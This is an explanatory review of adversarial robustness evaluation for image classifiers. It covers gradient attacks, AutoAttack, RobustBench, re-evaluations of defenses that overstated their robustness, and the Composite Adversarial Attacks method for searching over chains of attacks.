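# Searching automatically for combinations of adversarial attacks to measure robustness

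## Why measuring robustness by attack can make a model look too safe

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Researchers mostly measure it by running an attack algorithm against the model on a set of test inputs and counting how many the model still gets right. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is. Experts traditionally chose and tuned the attacks by hand. Since 2020, several research groups have built programs that do part of this work by trying existing attacks in many combinations, orders and settings, and keeping whatever makes the model fail on the most inputs. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

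### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced this weakness to simple arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of n pixels by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. This change can be large even when ε is small, because a picture can have many thousands of pixels and the shifts all push the sum the same way. Neural networks are not linear, but they seem to be close enough for the attack to work. A one-step attack based on this idea made one network misclassify 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits (MNIST), with each pixel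 moving by at most a quarter of its range.

The "stated limits" belong to the threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For images, the usual limit on capability is a norm, a measure of the size of the whole change. With x the original picture and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep

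‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the attacker's change. The ℓ2 norm (p = 2) measures that change as ordinary straight-line distance, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so every value may change by up to ε. A common test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, sets ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour channel. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

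Attackers fall into two main groups according to what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, so can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the predicted label. Some also have a similar model of their own to practise on. Evaluators normally assume white-box access, since a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones.

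### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which no permitted change produces an error. Write f(x) for the model's label, yᵢ for the true label of test input xᵢ, and n for the number of test inputs:

RA = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The words "for every" make this hard to compute. For ℓp limits the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as *RobustBlack* (2024) points out, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. So evaluators run an attack A, which returns one candidate A(xᵢ) for each input, and compute

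RA_A = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ.

An input that the model gets wrong without any help counts as broken from the start.

Anyone can verify that an attack succeeded on an input by measuring the adversarial example's distance from the original, running the model once and looking at the label. A failed attack is inconclusive, because either no adversarial example exists within the budget or one exists and the attack missed it. Since an attack can miss vulnerable inputs but its successes can all be verified, the measured robust accuracy is never below the true value, so RA ≤ RA_A for every attack A. A stronger attack lowers the measured figure and tightens the bound, but it usually takes more computation, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes.

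The inequality holds for one fixed set of test inputs, since results on different samples of 1,000 images can differ by chance. The inequality also requires that ε is small enough for each image to keep its true label, and that the model gives the same answer every time it is run on the same input. A model that adds random noise to its own computation may get an input wrong on one run and right on the next.

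Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called the gap between a model's measured and true robustness its obscurity to an attack. If one counts only errors, this gap is RA_A − RA. They retested two defenses that had each kept 75% accuracy under the attacks in their original evaluations. Stronger attacks cut one to below 10% and the other to 0%. A common cause of such gaps is gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. Respected attacks also miss many adversarial examples. On one MNIST classifier, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports an upper bound on robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points below the one from PGD, the most popular attack at the time.

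To refute a published robust accuracy of 60%, a critic has to break more than 40% of the same inputs. One more adversarial example is not enough, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes, because the figure already includes failures on 40% of them. A single counterexample does refute a certified claim, which covers every permitted change to a given input. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on text models, recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure behind them. That seems right for images too, since "60% robust" means 60% under a particular attack with particular settings.

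### The base attackers

A base attacker is one existing attack algorithm that serves as a building block. The same handful turn up in nearly every search system.

The oldest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. FGSM uses the whole budget in a single step. It takes little compute but is a weak attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it alone.

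Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one, the projection Π returns the picture to the nearest point within the budget:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses, and from this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. That has not held up well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the usual loss as two reasons why PGD fails. Their replacement, APGD, needs no chosen step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and pauses at set checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters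 of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. (The same paper introduced AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that became the standard test.)

PGD and APGD both need a loss to climb. Let zⱼ be the model's raw score, or logit, for class j. The customary choice is cross-entropy, −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The Carlini-Wagner margin loss is the best wrong score minus the right one:

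max over j ≠ y of zⱼ − z_y.

The margin, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit z_y, is positive exactly when the model errs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven loss functions and found that the quality of the resulting adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, until then the most often recommended, came last. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) presents MultiTargeted, which runs PGD on z_t − z_y and picks a different wrong class t at each restart. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying every logit by a constant doesn't change the loss.

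The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), looks for the smallest change that flips the label. At each step, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves onto it, with a bias towards the original picture. Once across, it moves part of the way back towards the original and repeats. It has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits does not affect it.

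Two other attacks need only the model's scores. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change only if it lowers the correct class's lead. The squares shrink during the run. SPSA, which Uesato and colleagues adapted from an older optimization method, shifts all the pixels in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the two losses, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient. Square Attack uses no gradients, and SPSA measures the change in loss over a finite distance, so both can succeed where gradient masking makes PGD fail.

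### Why different attacks break different inputs

Gowal and colleagues give a toy case with one input value and three classes, where the true class is 0. Moving the input left by ε makes class 2 win. Moving it right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to win. An attack that climbs the margin loss moves in whichever direction increases the loss at its starting point, so a random start in the right half ends at the right-hand edge, still correctly classified. Half of all starts fail this way, so at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted also uses two runs, one for each wrong class, and succeeds every time.

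Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Ordinary PGD with two restarts broke 96.16% of the breakable inputs, and MultiTargeted broke all of them. MultiTargeted's guarantee for linear classifiers does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues could construct cases where ordinary PGD does better. On one public MNIST model, their carefully tuned PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% robust accuracy against 88.36% for MultiTargeted.

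Cross-entropy can also fail because of rounding. When the model assigns almost all its probability to the right class, every term in the gradient is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. APGD with cross-entropy only reduced its accuracy to 79.67%, which made the model look almost perfectly robust, but APGD with the DLR loss and five restarts reduced it to 44.50%.

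Weaker attacks can also break images that the strongest one misses. On another model in the same evaluation, FAB broke no images, and the two APGD variants left 39.99% and 32.34% of the test images correctly classified. Square Attack left 20.44%, and all four attacks together left 18.50%, so about 2% of the test images withstood Square Attack but not one of the others.

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used these differences by switching from one loss to another partway through a single run. The switching version beat its single-loss counterparts on all 25 models they tried, and its path passed through more distant points. The later loss starts from the picture the earlier one produced, and chaining whole attacks works on the same idea.

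### Ensembles and chains

An attack ensemble runs several attacks separately on each original input and counts the input as broken if any of them succeeds. An attack policy, or chain, is an ordered sequence in which each attack starts from the previous one's output. For two attacks A and B, an ensemble tries A(x) and B(x), while a chain computes B(A(x)). Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) built their search around chains in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, reasoning that the first attack can move an image close to the model's decision boundary, where the second can succeed more easily. Because the changes add up, a chain under a norm limit has to bring the image back within that limit between attacks.

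An invented example with ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly before any attack, makes the difference concrete.

| Method | Images broken | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Attack B alone | 3, 4 | 80% |
| Ensemble of A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Chain: A, then B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

B looks like the weaker attack, but it breaks image 4, which A cannot, so the ensemble's figure is ten points lower than A's. Neither attack breaks image 5 from its original position, but A moves it closer to the boundary, and B can then push it across. The model is the same in all four rows, and every figure is a valid upper bound on its robustness. If image 6 also has an adversarial example that neither attack can reach in any order, the true figure is 40% or lower.

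A chain of attacks can do worse than an ensemble of the same attacks. Suppose A had moved image 4 to a part of the permitted region where B's gradients were no use. The chain would then miss an image that B breaks easily from the original, and if it also failed on image 5, it would score 70%, ten points worse than the ensemble. Order matters too, because running B before A may break a different set of images. To prevent one kind of loss, Mao and colleagues keep every intermediate picture, so that a later attack cannot undo an earlier success. In their opening illustration, running FGSM after a spatial attack (one that rotates and shifts the picture) produced an error rate 26% higher than the ensemble of the two, but this is a single pair, chosen to show the idea at its best.

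## Attacks chosen by experts, and the defenses they overrated

The experts who chose attacks by hand were often testing their own defenses, and their choices could make those defenses look more robust than they were. In three re-evaluations, one from 2018 and two from 2020, outsiders with better-chosen attacks lowered the robust accuracy of almost every defense they tried, in some cases from above 60% to zero.

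### Nine defenses from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the defenses relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the threat model each defense's designers had set.

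One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves every digit the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The designers knew this and wrote an attack for the encoded values, and the model kept 50% robust accuracy under it on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by running the model unchanged to get its answer but computing the gradient as if each jump from 0 to 1 were a gradual ramp.

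They named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It also works on defenses that clean up a picture with some function g before passing it to the classifier f. If g(x) stays close to x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

The result is a rough gradient, but over many steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to redraw the image before classifying it, had a claimed accuracy of 46%. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system because gradients vanish in such a long computation. BPDA avoided that computation and cut accuracy to 9%.

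Some of the other defenses added randomness. One switched off neurons at random, and its designers tested it with one gradient step computed from a single random draw. Another randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which lowered accuracy to 32.8%, and said that attacking the full range of patterns was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at every step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and reduced both models' accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

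The two defenses whose claims held up both used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The better known, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. The encoding had therefore made adversarial training less effective, probably because the model had trained only against the designers' weaker attack.

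### Thirteen defenses from 2018 to 2020

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and got past all of them, although the designers of ten had already run some adaptive test. They picked the defenses to cover a variety of ideas, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field, but they did report every defense they picked.

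They also needed few new techniques. The clearest case is a group of networks that vote together, trained to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using PGD and two close relatives with ten steps of ε/10 each. Ten such steps move a pixel by ε at most. A run that starts at a random point may need to move a pixel by up to 2ε to reach the far edge of the permitted range, so many runs would have stopped short. Tramèr and colleagues then changed the attack a little at a time:

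| Change to the attack, each added to the last | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: ten steps of ε/10 | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the survivors | 5% |
| Repeated runs of that attack | 0% |

The different attack was Brendel and Bethge's, which starts from a misclassified picture far from the original and moves closer to it along the decision boundary. Everything in the table is a setting or a published attack. Finding the combination didn't require understanding the defense, so a program might plausibly have found it.

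Other cases needed more insight. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255:

| Defense | What was wrong with the original attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Followed gradients that hold only over tiny distances | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Used gradients spoiled by rounding errors | 57% | under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | Used cross-entropy on a model with abnormal logits | 24% | under 0.5% |
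| ME-Net | Did not average gradients over the random masks | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged failed attacks instead of gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Used a loss that did not match the attacker's goal | 30% | 11% |

The k-winners-take-all model keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its loss jump as the picture changes. Its designers had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400 steps and still seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They succeeded by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture at each step.

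In asymmetrical adversarial training, a classifier picks a class, and a detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors. This used up a limited perturbation budget on irrelevant detectors, since only the chosen class's detector affects the result. A higher value of the attack's loss also did not always mean a more successful attack, so even a perfect optimizer could fail, and more steps or restarts would not have fixed this. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and raised only its detector's score.

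Tramèr and colleagues concluded from cases like these that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because for any given attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This seems right about any fixed set of attacks. It is a weaker argument against search, since a program that adjusts its attack to each model is not a fixed attack, and a program could have tried the sequence of adjustments that defeated the voting networks. The new loss for the detectors supports their conclusion better, because somebody had to notice that most of the detectors didn't matter.

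The pattern continued after 2020. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses that adaptive attacks then break. Adversarial training still holds up, but it scales poorly to large models and gives little protection under threat models other than the one used in training.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein took the opposite approach in 2020, and built one test to run unchanged on every model. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

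| Component | What it uses | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD with a targeted DLR loss | Gradients | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes |
| Targeted FAB | Gradients | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Scores only | One run of 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. On CIFAR-10 that means all of them. For a target class t, the loss is

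−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest logit. The ordinary DLR loss divides by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ instead. With that denominator, the targeted loss would stay at exactly −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target ranked third, and the attack would have nothing to climb. Targeting helped a good deal. On the CIFAR and ImageNet models (ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs), APGD with nine targets beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons. It also keeps FAB affordable, because the untargeted version has to compute a gradient for every class.

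AutoAttack is "parameter-free" in that the user has nothing to set. APGD adjusts its own step size, and Croce and Hein fixed everything else once for all datasets, models and norms. The fixed values include a momentum weight of 0.75, which carries part of each APGD step over into the next. A modified version for randomized models averages 20 gradients per step and leaves out FAB.

As in any attack ensemble, an input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommended this in 2018, advising evaluators to take the best attack for each image rather than the best attack overall. On one CIFAR-10 model, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77%, in the order of the table, and together they reduced it to 26.93%. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Each attack starts from the original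 image, so AutoAttack is an ensemble and not a chain.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and more than 30 for eight. The largest fall was on an MNIST model, from 64.25% to zero. The one exception was a model with a published 52.81%, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Its designers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized models, and all nine gave lower robust accuracy than published.

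Most of the original evaluations had relied on PGD or something weaker. Croce and Hein blame the overestimates on PGD's fixed step size, its usual loss, and the lack of variety among the attacks. Their comparison on 43 models gives a rough idea of how much the step size and the loss each mattered. The best general-purpose version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR, while APGD left 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy by four or five points, and automating the step size lowered it by one or two. But that version of PGD already had a sensible step size, and the voting networks show that a bad one can overstate accuracy by over twenty points. Averages also hide the worst failures, such as one model on which APGD left 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with targeted DLR.

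### RobustBench

AutoAttack became the standard test largely through a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. The leaderboard ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy at fixed perturbation budgets, including 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. Designers who have not shared their model can enter a score only temporarily, and the leaderboard marks it as unverified.

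To keep the test reliable, RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time and do not run an optimization loop while classifying. These restrictions exclude many of the tricks that had fooled earlier evaluators, but also some defenses that might work. Croce and colleagues accept this bias to keep the ranking trustworthy.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard's four ℓp tracks as of July 2026. The largest track, CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, had 98 models, the newest from 2024, so new entries seem to have slowed. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely adopted framework of its kind. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack remains RobustBench's default test. Croce and colleagues had promised to replace it if another attack with no settings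 to tune proved consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation.

The leaderboard still does not rank randomized models. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 76.63% for one such model on CIFAR-10, slightly above the leaderboard's best. However, they used the randomized version of AutoAttack, and they treat the leaderboard's figures as context rather than a direct comparison.

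### Three sources of overstatement

The errors in these re-evaluations fall into three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Some evaluators used weak attacks, such as the single gradient step against randomly switched-off neurons. A defense that compresses pictures to remove changes to a few pixels also faced a weak attack. Its designers made adversarial examples for an undefended model and checked whether compression repaired them. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together, the typical attack changed 14.8 pixels, about as many as with no defense. Evaluators could have fixed this problem by using stronger attacks, which were already available.

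Other evaluators chose a good attack but tuned it badly, as with the ten short steps against the voting networks. Programming errors have much the same effect. The evaluation of one detector left out the sign operation in PGD, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which for cross-entropy could range from 1 to 0.00001 or less. This PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a margin loss, and Tramèr and colleagues took the gap as a sign that something was wrong. The remedy for this kind of error is to try more settings, which a program can do well.

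A fixed set of strong, properly tuned attacks can also be a poor fit for a particular defense. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all model to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% by giving Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues reached 0.16% on a model of the same type, though perhaps not the same network. They also report that AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two of the four defenses that both groups tested, and that it can't be applied directly to detectors, which may reject a picture as well as classify it. In these cases the remedy may be another setting, a new loss or a substitute gradient. A search can find a new loss or substitute gradient only if someone has included it, or the parts to build it, among the options.

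### The case for a fixed test

A fixed test still has advantages over an adaptive one, most obviously that its results are comparable. In 2020 the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ results at 8/255 scored 59.53%, and by Bunzel's account the best on RobustBench in July 2026 scored 75.28%. Both figures come from AutoAttack at the same budget, so the difference reflects better models rather than weaker attacks, unless the newer models resist AutoAttack in particular. If each team had written its own attack, nobody could tell whether the models were better or the attacks weaker.

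Shortening an evaluation can easily make its results hard to compare with published ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tested on a quarter of the images, and its accuracies came out about half a point above the leaderboard's. That difference is close to the 0.7 points that separated the top two CIFAR-10 entries when Croce and colleagues described RobustBench.

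A fixed test also requires little expert time. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, formed hypotheses about its weak points and wrote attacks to test them. AutoAttack takes a few lines of code to run, and it used about as much computation as the original evaluations it corrected used on average.

Requiring AutoAttack stops designers from making a defense look good by choosing a weak attack or stopping an attack early. But they can still, knowingly or not, design a defense that happens to resist AutoAttack's four attacks, and this matters more as a field relies more on one test. The choice of perturbation budget, ε, is also arbitrary. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

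Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a definitive one. RobustBench likewise treats fixed and adaptive attacks as complementary. Its leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack beside each AutoAttack score.

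## Composite Adversarial Attacks: how the search builds a chain of attacks

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. In December 2020, Mao and colleagues proposed Composite Adversarial Attacks, in which a program chooses the attacks, their order and their settings by trying them out on a model. A slightly revised version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. The program only combines existing attacks, so its results depend on which attacks it can choose from and how well it searches.

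### The pool of attacks

Mao and colleagues count 32 operations, but no single search draws on all of them. They split the pool into three separate search spaces, one for each kind of limit on the attacker:

| Search space | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, PGD with the margin loss, MultiTargeted, SPSA | 6 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 versions of PGD, PGD with momentum and MultiTargeted; Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack; DDN; Square Attack | 6 |
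| Unrestricted | 17 image corruptions, a spatial attack, SPSA | 19 |

DDN enlarges the change while the model still classifies the picture correctly and shrinks it once the model misclassifies it. The last of the 32 is the identity operation, which leaves the picture unchanged and belongs to all three spaces.

Most of the ℓ∞ attacks are closely related. The four listed after FGSM are all versions of PGD, and only SPSA works without the model's gradients. The search space omits FAB and Square Attack, which make up half of AutoAttack, and anything like BPDA, which replaces a broken gradient with a usable one. Only SPSA would have had much chance against a defense such as thermometer encoding.

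The unrestricted space has no norm limit. Its corruptions are ordinary damage such as blur, fog, noise and JPEG compression, each at a mild fixed level. The spatial attack tries 125 combinations of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to five pixels each way) and keeps the one with the highest loss. Mao and colleagues took all these attacks from a public contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles.

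In the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 spaces, the program chooses two settings for each attack, its magnitude ε and its number of steps t. Mao and colleagues left step size out of the search by making PGD and related attacks adjust it automatically, as APGD does. Each attack has a fixed loss function, so the program can change the loss only by choosing a different attack. In the unrestricted space, every setting is fixed, so the program chooses only the attacks and their order.

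### The policy formula

An attack policy with N positions is a set of attacks nested inside one another:

s(x) = A_N( … A₂(A₁(x; ε₁, t₁); ε₂, t₂) … ; ε_N, t_N).

A₁ changes the original picture x with magnitude ε₁ over t₁ steps, A₂ changes the result further, and so on through A_N. N is three by default, and every image gets the same chain. The best ℓ∞ chain from a search on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, and PGD with the margin loss for 125, all with a magnitude of 8/255.

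The identity operation lets a three-position chain represent a shorter one. MultiTargeted followed by two identity operations is equivalent to MultiTargeted alone, so the search space includes each attack on its own. In the AAAI version, Mao and colleagues also use the operation to skip attacks within a finished chain. A chain of A, B and C then yields seven sub-policies: each attack alone, the pairs AB, AC and BC, and the whole chain. They run all seven as an ensemble.

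This removes the danger that A moves an image to a point where B no longer works, because B also starts from the original. The first version of the paper describes a weaker procedure, in which Mao and colleagues kept only the outputs of A, AB and ABC, so B never starts from the original image. The two versions report the same scores, so it isn't clear which procedure produced them. The paper reports 800 gradient evaluations for the best ℓ∞ chain, which fits a single pass. MultiTargeted attacks nine wrong classes in turn, so one pass takes 9 × 50 + 9 × 25 + 125 = 800. Running all seven sub-policies would take 1,400 even if they shared the results of their common first steps, minus any evaluations saved by dropping images already attacked successfully.

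### The two-attack illustration

In Mao and colleagues' example with FGSM and the spatial attack, the model classifies 90% of the images correctly without an attack, 65% under a single attack and 56% under the ensemble of both. When FGSM is run on the output of the spatial attack, accuracy falls to 30%. The "26% higher error rate" they report for the chain means 26 percentage points, from 44% for the ensemble to 70% for the chain.

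This comparison favors the chain, though. Each attack in the ensemble either moves the picture or alters its pixels, while the chain does both to the same picture. The chain can therefore produce pictures that neither attack alone is allowed to make, and some of the 26 points must come from this extra freedom. Under a norm limit, the chain and the ensemble must stay within the same set of pictures, so there is less reason to expect such a large gain.

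### Keeping the total change within ε

A chain stays within that set only if something limits the total change. Suppose the limit is 8/255, and the first attack raises a pixel by 6 levels and the next by another 5. Each change is within the limit, but the pixel is now 11 levels from its original value.

Mao and colleagues therefore put a re-projection step between attacks. It adds up the magnitudes so far, ε₁ + ε₂ + …, and compares the sum with the budget for the whole chain. If the sum is within the budget, the total change must be too, since the norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms. If the sum is over the budget, re-projection clips or rescales the accumulated change δ. In the usual form of these operations,

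- for ℓ∞, every entry of δ above ε becomes ε and every entry below −ε becomes −ε;
- for ℓ2, δ becomes δ × min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂), which shortens the change without turning it.

Re-projection reduces the change to the example pixel from 11 levels to 8. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it shrinks a change of length 0.8 to 0.5. Either reduction can make the model classify the picture correctly again, so an evaluator has to check success after re-projection. The final picture has to meet the same limit as the intermediate ones.

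The formula measures each attack's magnitude from the picture that attack receives. If the first attack has raised a pixel by the full 8 levels, the second can return it to its original value, but only a third could take it 8 levels below that. The ten short steps in the evaluation of the voting networks caused a similar problem. The sub-policies help here because they also let the second attack start from the original picture.

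### Ninety million chains

Mao and colleagues cut each setting down to eight evenly spaced values. In their published chains for a budget of 8/255, the magnitudes are whole multiples of 1/255 and the steps of gradient attacks are multiples of 25, with 200 as the maximum. With six attacks and the identity operation, each position in an ℓ∞ chain has 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 options. A chain of three has

448³ = 89,915,392

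possibilities, or about 90 million. (Mao and colleagues write of "thousands of possible policies", which is far too low by their own formula.)

Many of these are duplicates. FGSM always takes one step, so its eight step counts all give the same attack, and the identity operation has no settings. Removing the duplicates leaves 5 × 64 + 8 + 1 = 329 options per position and about 36 million chains, which is still far too many to test. The published search took three days on one GPU for about 420 chains, and at that speed 36 million would take about 700 years.

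The unrestricted space is much smaller. Twenty operations in three positions give 20³ = 8,000 chains, so a search of the same length would cover about 5% of them.

### The objective

The program needs a way to score a chain. Mao and colleagues object to attacks that buy a little extra strength with many restarts or target classes, some of which end up slower than black-box attacks. Their objective therefore rewards strength and penalizes steps:

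L(s) = −(number of images with f(s(x)) ≠ y) + α(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N).

The lower L is, the better the chain. The coefficient α sets how many broken images one extra step has to be worth.

As printed, the penalty counts steps, not gradient evaluations. A PGD step takes one gradient evaluation, but a MultiTargeted step takes nine, one for each target class. The formula would count 200 steps for the best ℓ∞ chain, which uses 800 gradient evaluations. If the program followed the formula literally, it under-penalised MultiTargeted by a factor of nine, which would favour chains that use MultiTargeted heavily.

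On CIFAR-10, the program scored each chain on 4,000 random training images, and Mao and colleagues then measured the best chain on all 10,000 test images. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 images for each purpose. Using separate images makes the comparison with AutoAttack fairer, since nobody had tuned AutoAttack on those test images either, but the upper bound on robust accuracy would be valid without them.

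### How NSGA-II searches

Strength and cost usually pull in different directions, so there may be no chain that is best at both. One chain dominates another if it breaks at least as many images in at most as many steps, and does strictly better on one of the two counts. The Pareto front is the set of chains that no other chain dominates. Here are four invented chains, each tested on 4,000 images:

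| Chain | Steps | Images broken | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 2,000 | none |
| Q | 250 | 2,004 | none |
| R | 400 | 2,010 | none |
| S | 300 | 2,002 | Q |

Q breaks more images than S in fewer steps, so S is a poor choice whatever the user's priorities. P, Q and R form the Pareto front, and the choice among them depends on how much more computation the user will accept to break a few more images.

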